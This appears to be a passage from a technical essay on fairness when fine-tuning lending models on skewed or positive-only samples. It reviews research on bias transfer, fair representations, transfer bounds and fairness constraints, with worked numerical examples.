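Fine-tuning on a missing-cell sample can raise the protected group's scores without increasing the loss on any defaulter, because the sample contains no protected defaulters. Raising the other group's scores would increase the loss on its defaulters. Suppose the source model gives everyone a 60% chance of repaying, and the lender fine-tunes it on 25 protected repayers, 300 other repayers and 200 other defaulters. Each repayer pushes their group's scores up by 0.4, and each defaulter pushes them down by 0.6. For the other group, the pushes total 120 in each direction and cancel out. For the protected group, they total 10 up and nothing down. If 10 of the 25 protected borrowers had defaulted, that group's pushes would also have cancelled out, at 6 in each direction.

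If a model has an indicator A that is 1 for the protected group, it can keep reducing its loss by increasing A's weight, until it approves every protected applicant regardless of credit history. Whether the protected group is coded 1 or 0 matters mainly early in training. If it is coded 0, its repayers at first raise the intercept, and therefore everyone's score, but the other group's defaulters then lower A's weight until it cancels the increase for their group.

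Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, provide a formula that separates this shortcut from other effects of skewed data. They divide a person's data into core features, c, which carry real information about the label, and an attribute, a, such as group membership:

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

The first factor is the evidence from the core features. The second is greater than 1 if the attribute is more common among people with that label than among similar people in general, and the third is the label's overall frequency. In the missing-cell sample, protected borrowers make up 7.7% of repayers but 4.8% of all borrowers. If credit history is uninformative, the second factor for repayment is 1.62. Multiplying it by the overall repayment rate of 0.62 gives a repayment probability of 1, when the true rate is 0.6. For default, the second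 factor is zero, so the model cannot predict that a protected borrower will default, however bad their credit history is.

Everyone in a positive-only sample belongs to the same group, so the second factor for repayment is 1. The third factor, the share of repayers, is also 1, which is why the scores rise. A positive-only sample can therefore raise scores in both groups, while a missing-cell sample mainly distorts decisions about the group with the missing outcome.

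The shortcut takes longer to develop than the general rise in scores. Averaged over 525 borrowers, the unbalanced push is only 0.019 per step, compared with 0.45 in the positive-only example. A lender that trains for a few small steps may hardly notice the shortcut, but one that trains until the loss stops falling should expect it. The more the other features reveal the group, the less dropping the group column weakens the shortcut. Yang and colleagues note that image classifiers often rely on backgrounds and textures in the same way.

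### Who is harmed

When the positive label is favourable, the direct result is false approvals. Suppose fine-tuning leads the lender to approve 270 of the 300 protected applicants who would repay, up from 180, and 140 of the 200 who would default, up from 40. Decisions about the other group stay the same. The protected group's true positive rate is now 0.9, above the other group's 0.8, so the old disadvantage is gone as measured by equal opportunity. But the gap in false positive rates has grown from 0.1 to 0.4, and 100 of the 190 additional borrowers default, which may leave them with debts they cannot pay and worse credit records.

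Over-acceptance can also hide poor ranking, meaning that the model poorly separates the group's likely repayers from its likely defaulters. Of the 190 people who receive the additional loans, 90 repay. Picking 190 people at random from the 280 protected applicants the lender used to reject would have produced about 81 repayers on average, so the fine-tuned model barely improves on chance.

Raising the intercept adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, but fine-tuning also changes the weights on individual features, which can change the ranking. Suppose the source model uses existing debt, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of −1, and all five borrowers have a debt of 0.7. Each time the intercept rises by 1, the weight on debt rises by 0.7. Once the intercept has risen by 1.6, the weight has gone from −1 to +0.12, and more debt improves an applicant's score.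 The sample contains no defaulters with higher debts, who would have held the weight down.

Group fairness measures can fail to detect this. A model that approves everyone in both groups satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds without using anyone's credit history.

The effect on the other group depends partly on whether the lender has a limited budget. If the lender approves everyone above a fixed threshold, a higher intercept produces more loans and more defaults in both groups. If it can fund only 520 loans and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores, a higher intercept doesn't change who gets them. But an extra increase in the protected group's scores shifts loans away from the other group, including from some people who would have repaid.

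When the positive label is unfavourable, the same mechanism produces false accusations. Slack and colleagues also tested their method on US communities, labelling a community positive if it was in the top half of its state for violent crime. The protected group was communities where African-Americans were the largest or second-largest racial group. The researchers fine-tuned on ten randomly chosen communities. Had all ten been high-crime communities from the protected group, ordinary fine-tuning would have raised the predicted risk for similar communities with little crime. Likewise, a benefits agency that fine-tuned a fraud model on five proven cases from a minority would flag more honest members of that minority.

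If the sample leaves out protected-group members who repaid their loans, rather than those who defaulted, the shortcut lowers the group's scores, and people who would have repaid lose access to loans.

### When a few positive examples help

Raising a group's scores is the right correction if the source model rejects too many of the group's qualified members, as it does in the lending example. Suppose fine-tuning raised the protected group's true positive rate from 0.6 to 0.8 and its false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.3, matching the other group. The lender would make 80 more loans, of which 60 would be repaid. Accuracy within the group would rise from 68% to 76%, and all three fairness gaps would close.

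The examples on which the source model was most mistaken have the most influence, which helps correct its mistakes. If the model gives a known repayer a 0.2 probability of repaying, the gradient is −0.8, but if it gives 0.95, the gradient is only −0.05. However, the gradient never becomes positive, so training keeps raising the scores after it has corrected the mistakes.

Fine-tuning on such a sample works best when the model ranks the protected group's members well but scores them all too low. In the worked example, other applicants get an advantage of 0.3 solely because of their group. With a separate indicator for each group, three training steps are enough to cancel this advantage. The same steps also raise the intercept by 0.34, so the lender would have to make the threshold stricter to avoid approving too many people in both groups. If the protected group is coded as 0, no number of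 steps can remove the advantage, because the group weight never changes. If the source model also ranks the group's members badly, raising all their scores cannot correct the ranking, and the changes to individual weights depend on what the five borrowers happened to have in common.

More balanced data can correct a source model with less risk of overshooting. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) found this in *Fair Generative Models via Transfer Learning*, where they took image generators trained mostly on pictures of women and adapted them using a small set with equal numbers of women and men. A lender with only positive files could instead add a penalty for moving far from the source model's weights. This limits how far the scores can rise, but staying close to the source model does not guarantee fairness. *Discriminatory Transfer* (Lan and Huan, 2017) tested such a penalty on crime data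 that included both outcomes. As the penalty grew stronger, predictions at first became more accurate but less equal between groups, even when the source model had almost equal true positive rates on its own task.

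## How much of the source model's fairness or bias survives

Fine-tuning on the lender's five files raises scores but leaves much of the source model unchanged, including some of its bias. Researchers call this persistence of bias "bias transfer", and they disagree about how often it happens. Others have tried to make fairness persist by building it into the source model or by adding a fairness term during adaptation. Almost all of their methods need data from cells that a positive-only sample leaves empty.

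### Biases that the target data leave alone

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) starts with a linear model. A feature that is zero in every fine-tuning example keeps its old weight, as the group code did in the earlier worked example. If there are fewer examples than features, some combinations of features are also absent from every example, and fine-tuning doesn't change the model's response to them.

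In that example, the other group keeps its advantage of 0.3 after fine-tuning, though it doesn't affect decisions once the model approves everyone. If the lender tightened the threshold after 28 steps to reject weak applicants again, protected applicants would need a credit score about 0.08 higher than others, compared with 0.10 before fine-tuning. The gap shrinks only because the weight on the credit score has grown.

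Salman and colleagues also planted a bias in neural networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a source model on the result. They then adapted the model to other tasks, using training images without squares. When they added a square to test images that the adapted models had classified correctly, the models often got them wrong. Retraining every layer instead of only the last weakened this effect but did not remove it. They then tried to counteract the bias by adding squares to the training images for the new tasks, equally often in every class. This worked when they retrained every layer, but only partly when they retrained just the last.

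Their experiment with faces is closer to the lender's problem. The source data over-represented old men and young women, so the source model tended to label men "old" and women "young". The researchers fine-tuned it on pictures of women only, half young and half old. The adapted model was still more likely to label men "old", even when they retrained every layer.

| Target data | Last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
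|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Bias persists | Bias persists but is weaker |
| Yellow squares equally common in every class | Some bias persists | Bias disappears |
| Women only, half young and half old | Bias persists | Bias persists |

Adding men to the target data, with both ages equally common, did not remove the bias when only the last layer could change. The women-only set had both labels, but the lender's files have only one group and one label, so they contain even less information that could correct a difference in how the model treats the groups.

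Biases that nobody planted can persist too. ImageNet models associate yellow circles with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball class, and found that adding a yellow circle to a picture still affected the model's predictions. Models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not sensitive to the circle in this way.

### Overwriting a bias with different target data

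Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, retrained all the layers in every experiment and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained a deliberately biased source model to classify celebrities' faces by gender, and three comparison models to recognise hats, fringes and chubbiness. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes, and measured the difference between women's and men's false positive rates. The difference was larger with the biased source model than with the comparison models for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven.

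Three factors help to explain which biases transferred:

- **Correlation level** is the share of people with the attribute who are women. The more closely an attribute was tied to gender in the target data, the more the source model's bias mattered.
- **Salience** is how easily a model learns to recognise the attribute compared with gender. Biases transferred more when gender was the easier of the two to learn.
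- **The number of fine-tuning examples** determined how long the bias lasted. For earrings, the biased and comparison models converged after about 512 images, but for eye bags they needed about 4,096.

The evidence for the first two factors is a regression on only 22 observations, with wide confidence intervals, though both exclude zero. The third factor suggests a poor outcome for a lender with five examples.

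Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the make-up of the fine-tuning set. Women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the test data. MoCo, a popular pre-trained model, had a false positive rate 0.46 higher for men than for women when fine-tuned on data with the same 20%. The researchers raised the share of women in the fine-tuning data without changing the test data, first by replacing images while keeping the total at 1,024, and then by reweighting the existing images. The table shows women's false positive rate minus men's, and the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks positives above negatives (1 is perfect).

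| Women's share in the fine-tuning data | Gap, new images | AUC, new images | Gap, reweighting | AUC, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.46 | 0.88 | −0.45 | 0.892 |
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 | −0.34 | 0.886 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.86 |

Adding new images reduced the gap more than reweighting did, but reweighting also helped and required no additional data. With only 128 images, stronger changes were needed. The lender could use neither method with only its five files. Adding images would correspond to adding files from the other three cells, which it does not have, and reweighting five protected repayers cannot show the model what a defaulter looks like.

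Under-representation gave similar results. Wang and Russakovsky compared source models trained on only one form of a category, such as blond hair within "light hair", with models trained on only the other form. After fine-tuning, a model's AUC on a form was lower if its source model had not been trained on that form, by 0.124 with 128 images and 0.036 with 1,024. They also fine-tuned a model to recognise household objects from around the world. It had been pre-trained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries. Raising the share of geographically diverse images in a 128-image sample from 10% to 20% increased its accuracy from 8.4% to 21.7%. A source model pre-trained on more diverse photographs and fine-tuned on the original mixture reached only 13.1%.

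### Why the studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky think frozen layers probably explain why their conclusion differs from that of Salman and colleagues. The yellow-square result supports this, because balanced target data removed that bias once all the layers could change. But frozen layers cannot explain the women-only result, in which the bias survived full retraining. The target data matter there because they contained no men whose ages could contradict the source model, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's corrected data sets contained equal numbers of women and men.

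Studies of other kinds of model also suggest that bias in the source model is a poor guide to bias after adaptation. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, adapted 29 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to answer questions about pictures and write captions. The correlations between bias before and after adaptation showed no consistent pattern across 28 combinations of bias measure, task and protected attribute. The researchers think this is because developers usually adapt CLIP to work with a language model whose parameters stay fixed, and this training makes the internal representations of different CLIP models more alike.

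Ramos and colleagues also found that the amount of bias depended on the images they used to measure it. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures containing guitars. Likewise, a lender could receive a source model that has a good average fairness score but performs unfairly for people like the lender's applicants.

According to Ramos and colleagues, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed and colleagues, 2022) found that bias in the fine-tuning data affected the final text model much more than bias from pre-training did. However, correcting the fine-tuning data helped only models that had not been pre-trained, which makes Wang and Russakovsky's remedy look less dependable outside image recognition.

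Bias is therefore most likely to survive when fine-tuning changes few layers, uses few examples, or includes no cases that contradict it. The lender's sample meets the last two conditions, while the optimistic results come from larger, more varied samples. But the earlier calculations show that five positive labels can change many decisions. The lender could end up with a model that keeps the source model's bias between groups and also starts approving too many people.

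### Building fairness into the representation

If biases in a model's internal features can persist, fairness might persist as well. This is the idea behind LAFTR, the method introduced in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018). The paper considers a data owner who supplies processed data to companies that may not care about fairness. The owner wants any classifier built on the data to be fair, even if its developer takes no precautions.

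LAFTR trains an encoder, which turns each person's features into a new set of numbers called a representation. Three other networks use the representation: a classifier predicts the outcome, a decoder reconstructs the original features, and an adversary predicts the person's group. The objective is

αL(classifier) + βL(decoder) + γL(adversary).

The first two terms are errors, the third is the adversary's success, and α, β and γ weight the three terms. Training alternates between updating the encoder, classifier and decoder to lower the total and updating the adversary to raise it. The encoder therefore learns to remove information about the group while keeping as much other information as possible.

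For demographic parity, the adversary's score is the share of protected people it identifies correctly, plus the share of others it identifies correctly, minus 1. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. Madras and colleagues prove that no classifier using the representation can have a parity gap larger than the best possible adversary's score.

The lender's source model illustrates the proof. It approves 60% of the other group and 44% of the protected group. An adversary could predict "other" for everyone the model approves and "protected" for everyone it rejects. It would be right about 60% of the others and 56% of the protected applicants, so it would score 0.60 + 0.56 − 1 = 0.16, which is the parity gap. The best adversary must score at least 0.16. So if the best adversary scores close to zero, no classifier built on the representation can have a large gap.

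For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, and the method measures its success separately for each of the four combinations of group and outcome. The version for equal opportunity uses only the two combinations with the advantaged outcome. Madras and colleagues treat Y=0 as that outcome, so their version compares false positive rates, but the same method works for true positive rates.

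"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" (LAFTR) tested transfer on the insurance records of over 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the protected attribute. The encoder was trained with the equalized-odds objective, using an index of patients' risk of death as the outcome. It was then frozen, and ordinary classifiers were trained on its representation to predict insurance claims for ten medical conditions. LAFTR gave the smallest equalized-odds gap (here the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates) on seven of the ten conditions. On average, the gap was about 20% smaller than for models trained directly on the original data, and accuracy was slightly lower. Features from a network trained with a fairness penalty on its predictions alone were, on average, no fairer after transfer than features from an ordinary network. This supports applying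 the adversary to the representation.

The theory does not fully cover this success, because the equalized-odds guarantee applies to the outcome used to train the encoder, and the ten conditions were different outcomes. Some group information also remained, since a new network could predict patients' age group with 76% accuracy, compared with 74% for always guessing the larger group.

LAFTR's fairness term uses only source data, so the lender needs examples from the other cells only in the old region. If the lender froze the encoder and trained only a new classifier on the five files, the guarantee would still apply, provided that each group's applicants in the new region resembled those in the old one. The classifier would still drift towards approving everyone, but at about the same rate for both groups. Retraining the encoder would void the guarantee. Recalculating the adversary's score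 on the five files would not restore it, because an adversary that always guessed "protected" would be right every time, whatever the representation contained. Slack and colleagues later used LAFTR as a comparison method with 10, 30 and 50 target examples.

### Bounding the change between regions

How similar the two regions need to be is the subject of Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*. They also define equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, and prove a bound of this form:

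target gap ≤ source gap + ½d₀ + ½d₁ + sampling error + λ.

d₀ measures how much the protected group's members whose true label is negative differ between the source and the target, and d₁ does the same for the other group. The last term, λ, is small if some classifier makes few errors on these people in both the source and the target. The bound counts the two groups equally, however small the minority is, whereas an ordinary comparison of two regions could miss a change that affected only a few people. For equalized odds, the bound has four distances, one for each combination of group and true label.

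Schumann and colleagues simulated what happens when one distance is large. They trained a linear classifier on source data, then moved the minority's positives and negatives in the target data until they had swapped places. The majority's false positive rate stayed near 0%, but the minority's rose to nearly 100%.

If the lender uses the true-positive-rate version of the bound, it needs repayers from both groups in both regions. The five files give some information about one of the two distances and none about the other. Even with examples in every cell, the bound needs a lot of data to guarantee anything. For a linear classifier with two features and 95% confidence, the sampling error alone is about 15 with five examples per cell, and it falls below 1, the largest possible gap, only at around 3,700 per cell. The bound is more useful for identifying what must stay the same than for calculating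 a number.

The researchers turned that list into a training method. The model learns from source and target data together, with two penalties added to the prediction loss. The "fairness head" penalises differences between the groups' predictions, and the "transfer head" penalises differences between source and target predictions. Both compare only people whose true label is negative. The experiments used the same data set for source and target but different protected attributes, so a model might, for example, carry fairness over from sex to race. The table shows the smallest gap in false positive rates with 1,000 source examples and 50 target examples per group. Adult contains incomes from the 1994 US census, and COMPAS is the data set of criminal defendants mentioned earlier.

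| Data and direction of transfer | Fairness head on source | Fairness head on target | Fairness heads on both | Both, plus transfer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex to race | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Adult, race to sex | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| COMPAS, sex to race | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS, race to sex | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The transfer head helped in every case, though the evidence is weaker for Adult than for COMPAS because the Adult results varied a lot between runs. But with 1,000 target examples per group, it no longer helped on Adult. These figures are the best the researchers reached while varying the strength of the penalties. A lender without test data from all the cells could not tell which setting was best.

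Both penalties use only negatives, so a positive-only sample would give them no target data. A version for positives could still compare protected repayers in the two regions. It would limit the rise in scores by discouraging the model from scoring the five new borrowers far above similar borrowers in the old region. The source data might help even more, because they include defaulters from both groups, whose labels push scores down at every step. This works only if the lender has the old region's records as well as the model trained on them.

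### Retraining only part of the network

A lender that cannot change how the developer trained the source model might instead add a fairness penalty during fine-tuning. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, recommend applying the penalty to the last layer only. This could work even though Salman and colleagues found that biases survive in frozen layers, because those layers can also contain useful features, and a new last layer can give the useful ones more weight.

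Mao and colleagues checked this with a model trained to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Only 1% of the pictures showed blond men, and the model's accuracy in its worst cell was 27%. They then retrained the last layer on 428 images that showed only the hair, 107 from each cell. Accuracy on other hair-only images was at least 86% in every cell, so the frozen layers must already have learned to recognise hair colour.

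Their full method replaces the last layer and trains the new one to minimise

prediction loss + α(false positive gap + false negative gap),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and the gaps use predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. The fine-tuning data contain the same number of examples from every cell. For hair colour this meant 1,569 images per cell, because there were only 1,569 blond men in the training and validation data. The table gives the equalized-odds gap, measured as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

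| Layers trained and correction used | Gap in training | Gap in testing | Test accuracy (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 91.4% |
| Last layer, no correction | 0.308 | 0.327 | 91.3% |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 90.8% |
| Last layer, penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 89.2% |

Training every layer with the penalty produced a model that was perfectly fair on the training data but very unfair on new data. The network had learned to classify every training image correctly, which made all the gaps zero and left the penalty with no effect. The last layer alone has too few parameters to fit every training image.

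The method also worked when the source model came from a different task. With a model pre-trained on ImageNet, balanced data reduced the gap in hair-colour predictions from 0.412 to 0.114, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.062. The penalty alone reduced it only to 0.302. On a second set of faces, where the task was to predict age, the penalty alone slightly increased the gap. Balancing the four cells equally therefore seems to matter more than the penalty when a model is adapted to a new task.

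Mao and colleagues also tried updating one block of layers at a time, rather than only the last layer, and froze the rest. Every choice except the input layer avoided the overfitting, and an early block usually gave the best results. How many weights can change seems to matter more than which ones.

None of this helps a lender with a positive-only sample. Balancing the data means cutting every cell to the size of the smallest, which is zero. Measuring the false negative gap requires repayers from both groups, and measuring the false positive gap requires defaulters from both. If the software counted the missing group's average as zero, the false negative "gap" would be the average probability of default that the model gives the five borrowers. The penalty would then shrink as their scores rose, so it would push the model in the same direction as the prediction loss.

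### When removing group information creates bias

LAFTR and the transfer head both work by making groups or regions look alike to the model. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that this can create new bias. They distinguish two goals. Under marginal invariance, the model's representation has the same distribution in both groups, which guarantees demographic parity. Under class-conditional invariance, the distributions match among people with the same outcome, which guarantees equalized odds. LAFTR's first two objectives correspond to these goals.

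Marginal invariance causes trouble when base rates differ. If π₀ and π₁ are the shares of each group with a positive outcome, and e₀ and e₁ are the model's error rates in each group, then any model that satisfies demographic parity must also satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

If a model approves a share r of a group in which a share π would repay, it must make the wrong decision for at least |r − π| of the group. Demographic parity makes r the same for both groups, so their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their repayment rates. In the lending example, 60% of each group would repay, so the bound is zero and parity need not reduce accuracy. If only 30% of protected applicants would repay, the error rates would have to add up to at least 0.30. With 500 applicants in each group, that is at least 150 wrong decisions, and all of them could fall on one group.

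Parikh and colleagues tested the argument on five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks. In the tabular data, they widened the gap in base rates by removing 50% or 75% of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. In Adult, this lowered the share of women with high incomes from 11% to 6% or 3%, compared with 31% of men, so the bound was about 0.25 or 0.28. In a Dutch census, it lowered the share of women in high-level occupations from 33% to 20% or 11%, compared with 62% of men, so the bound was about 0.42 or 0.51.

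They removed the examples from both the training data and the test data, so the experiments represent populations whose base rates really differ, not a biased sample from an unchanged population. This table gives the results with half of the positives removed.

| Data and measure | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: AUC | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
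| Adult: demographic parity gap | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Adult: equalized odds gap | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Adult: predictive parity gap | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Dutch: AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Dutch: demographic parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Dutch: equalized odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Dutch: predictive parity gap | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Marginal invariance almost eliminated the demographic parity gap, but it made the model worse at ranking people and widened the other gaps. The Dutch result is more convincing than the Adult one because it held when the threshold was 0.5 instead of one chosen on validation data. At 0.5, marginal invariance still widened the equalized-odds gap on Dutch, from 0.06 to 0.22. On Adult it narrowed the gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model then labelled very few people positive in either group. Across all seven tasks, marginal invariance widened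 the equalized-odds gap in four and narrowed it in three, including both X-ray tasks.

Class-conditional invariance looks much better in the table, but its result on Adult is uncertain. The paper's appendix lists equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for the individual training runs, which are inconsistent with the table's average of 0.08. On the Dutch data, the individual runs have gaps of 0.06 or 0.07, still far below those for marginal invariance. Class-conditional invariance can also remove useful information. If one group's patients tend to have a more severe form of a disease, giving both groups' patients the same distribution of representations removes that difference.

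Class-conditional invariance copes better than marginal invariance with a move to a new population. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them as the base rates moved apart. When they had removed 75% of one group's positives from the test data, the demographic parity gap under marginal invariance had grown from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap under class-conditional invariance had fallen from 0.05 to 0.03. This fits the earlier result that equalized odds survives a change in base rates if the people within each combination of group and label stay the same.

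A lender choosing a source model would therefore be safer with one trained for class-conditional invariance, unless it knew that the groups' base rates were close. It cannot determine this from a skewed sample, which may be misleading. In the missing-cell sample described earlier, all 25 protected borrowers repaid, compared with 60% of the others. A lender using those rates in the bound would conclude that demographic parity must add at least 0.40 to the combined error rates. Among the region's actual applicants, the two groups repay equally often, so the bound is zero.

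## Fairness constraints and reweighting on skewed data

Training with a fairness constraint picks the most accurate classifier among those that satisfy a measure such as equal opportunity. The constraint cannot improve accuracy on the training data, but if those data misrepresent the population, it can rule out classifiers that fit the data well and make mistakes on the population. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that equal opportunity can sometimes recover exactly the classifier that complete data would have produced. Their proof requires at least a few examples of every combination of group and label.

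### How equal opportunity can repair biased data

Blum and Stangl assume a best possible rule, which here approves only applicants with strong credit histories. It approves the same share p of each group, and each person's true outcome contradicts it with probability η, which is below one half. Because p and η are the same for both groups, the groups also repay at the same rate. What counts as a strong history may differ between groups, so the lender cannot simply learn one group's rule from the other group's data.

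The training data then omit some people in the protected group who repaid. Each of these people stays in the data with probability β, regardless of credit history. The other group's data are complete.

Blum and Stangl illustrate the danger with p = 1/2, η = 1/3 and β = 1/3. The table uses these values for 900 applicants from the protected group.

| Protected applicants | Repayers in the population | Defaulters in the population | Repayers in the data | Defaulters in the data |
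|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong history | 300 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Weak history | 150 | 300 | 50 | 300 |

Among protected applicants with strong histories, defaulters now outnumber repayers. The rule that is best for the full population makes 200 errors on these data, approving 150 defaulters and rejecting 50 repayers. Rejecting every protected applicant makes only 150 errors, so ordinary training produces a model that does that. In the full population, this model would be wrong about 450 of the 900 protected applicants, compared with 300 under the best rule.

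Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects every protected repayer must also reject every repayer in the other group, which adds to its errors. Suppose the other group has 1,800 applicants. The best rule makes 600 errors among them and blanket rejection makes 900. Over both groups, the best rule now makes fewer errors, 800 compared with 1,050. The best rule also satisfies the constraint on the biased data, because losing repayers at random does not change the share of them who have strong histories. That share is two thirds in the population, in the biased data and in the other group.

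Let r be the protected group's share of the population. With unlimited data, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

The first term reflects the extra errors that blanket rejection causes in the other group. The second reflects its effect on apparent errors in the protected group, and is negative when blanket rejection reduces those apparent errors. In the example, the inequality holds as long as the protected group makes up less than three quarters of the population. The inequality holds for every β above zero if η is below 1/3 and the protected group is a minority. Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

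### Other constraints and simple reweighting

Blum and Stangl also consider mislabelling, in which some repayers from the protected group appear in the data as defaulters. The table shows which corrections can recover the best rule. The last column combines mislabelling with the loss of repayers, defaulters or both.

| Correction | Missing repayers | Mislabelled repayers | Missing and mislabelled people |
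|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, if the groups' sizes and the noise allow | Yes, with a similar condition | Yes, with two conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, with the same condition as equal opportunity | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

Equalized odds still works when repayers are missing, because all the defaulters remain in the data and the best rule's false positive rate is unchanged. When some repayers in the protected group are mislabelled as defaulters, the ones the rule approves count as false positives. This raises the group's false positive rate, so the best rule violates the constraint.

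Demographic parity fails because the best rule approves half of the other group but only 250 of the 600 protected people left in the data. Sharma and Deshpande nevertheless derive conditions under which it succeeds. In the example, it would work if the protected group made up less than five eighths of the population. The two results differ because their formula uses each group's mix of strong and weak histories from before the bias. A lender with files on all its applicants could therefore check parity on those files without knowing the outcomes, and the best rule would pass.

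Reweighting multiplies the penalty for rejecting a protected repayer by 1/β. In the example, each repayer counts three times, so the 100 with strong histories correctly count as 300 against 150 defaulters. The lender can work out β if it knows the groups repay equally often. The other group has one repayer for every defaulter, while the protected group's data have one for every three, so β must be 1/3.

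But reweighting can fail when two errors cancel out in the repayment rate. Suppose the protected group has 600 repayers and 1,800 defaulters, and the best rule separates them perfectly. The data omit two thirds of the defaulters and mislabel half of the repayers as defaulters. That leaves 300 people labelled as repayers and 900 labelled as defaulters, so the repayment rate is still the correct 25% and reweighting changes nothing. The true repayers are now split evenly between the two labels, so training doesn't favor approving them over rejecting them. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule in this example.

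### How much data the guarantee needs

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the theory with finite samples. They simulated data with a 20% minority, set η to 0.4 and trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under an equalized-odds constraint. Averaged over all levels of bias, the model's predictions matched the best rule's on 84% of test cases after training on 300 examples, 94% after 3,000 and 98% after 30,000. With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positives deleted, they matched on only about 64% of minority cases. Even with 3,000 examples, a model without the constraint did better when 20% or less of the minority's positives were deleted.

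The assumption of equal base rates matters even more. When the best rule accepted 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority, the constrained model agreed with it on just 42% of minority cases, despite 30,000 training examples. The best rule's true positive rate is

p(1 − η) / (p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η),

which is 0.60 for the minority and 0.86 for the majority. It would violate the constraint even on complete data, so a model that obeys the constraint cannot match it.

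Sharma and Deshpande relax some of the other assumptions. They let the chance that an outcome contradicts the best rule vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half. They also prove a similar result for any population, but it applies only to the people on whom an ideal classifier would not abstain, and only if that classifier already satisfies equal opportunity among them. Another version covers any type of model, provided that small changes in people's outcome probabilities would not change which classifier is best. This version requires protected repayers and defaulters to enter the data at nearly equal rates, which rules out severe skew between them.

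### When protected defaulters are missing

Loan records are more likely to lack defaulters than repayers. Let β₊ and β₋ be the chances that a protected repayer and a protected defaulter stay in the data. Blum and Stangl's theorem then needs a second inequality, which prevents blanket approval:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊) > 0.

Removing two thirds of the defaulters from the same 900 protected applicants, while keeping all the repayers, leaves 300 repayers and 50 defaulters with strong histories, and 150 repayers and 100 defaulters with weak ones. Repayers now outnumber defaulters even among applicants with weak histories, so ordinary training approves everyone in the group. Equal opportunity again prevents this, because a model that did so would also have to approve all 1,800 people in the other group. As before, the best rule makes 800 errors in total and blanket approval makes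 1,050.

Blum and Stangl's definition of recovery requires β₋ to be above zero. Setting β₋ to zero in the example shows why. The data then contain 450 protected repayers and no protected defaulters, while the other group's data remain complete. Approving everyone makes 900 errors, all in the other group. The best rule makes 600 errors there and rejects 150 protected repayers, making 750 errors in total. Equal opportunity therefore still stops the model from approving everyone, but it would not if the protected group were more than half of the population.

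The constraint requires the protected group's true positive rate to be two thirds, the same as the other group's, but it does not determine which protected applicants to approve. These three rules all meet the constraint and make the same number of errors on the data.

| Rule for protected applicants | True positive rate | Errors in the data | False positive rate in the population | Errors among all 900 |
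|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong histories | 0.67 | 150 | 0.33 | 300 |
| Approve a random two thirds | 0.67 | 150 | 0.67 | 450 |
| Approve all weak histories and a random half of strong ones | 0.67 | 150 | 0.83 | 525 |

The last rule selects worse applicants over better ones, but the data contain no evidence against it. Blum and Stangl prove that, of two rules with the same true positive rate, the one closer to the best rule fits the data better. This advantage is proportional to β₋, so it disappears when no defaulters remain in the data.

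The lender could break the tie by assuming that the same rule suits both groups. But Blum and Stangl point out that the lender could then learn the rule from the other group, without the protected group's biased data.

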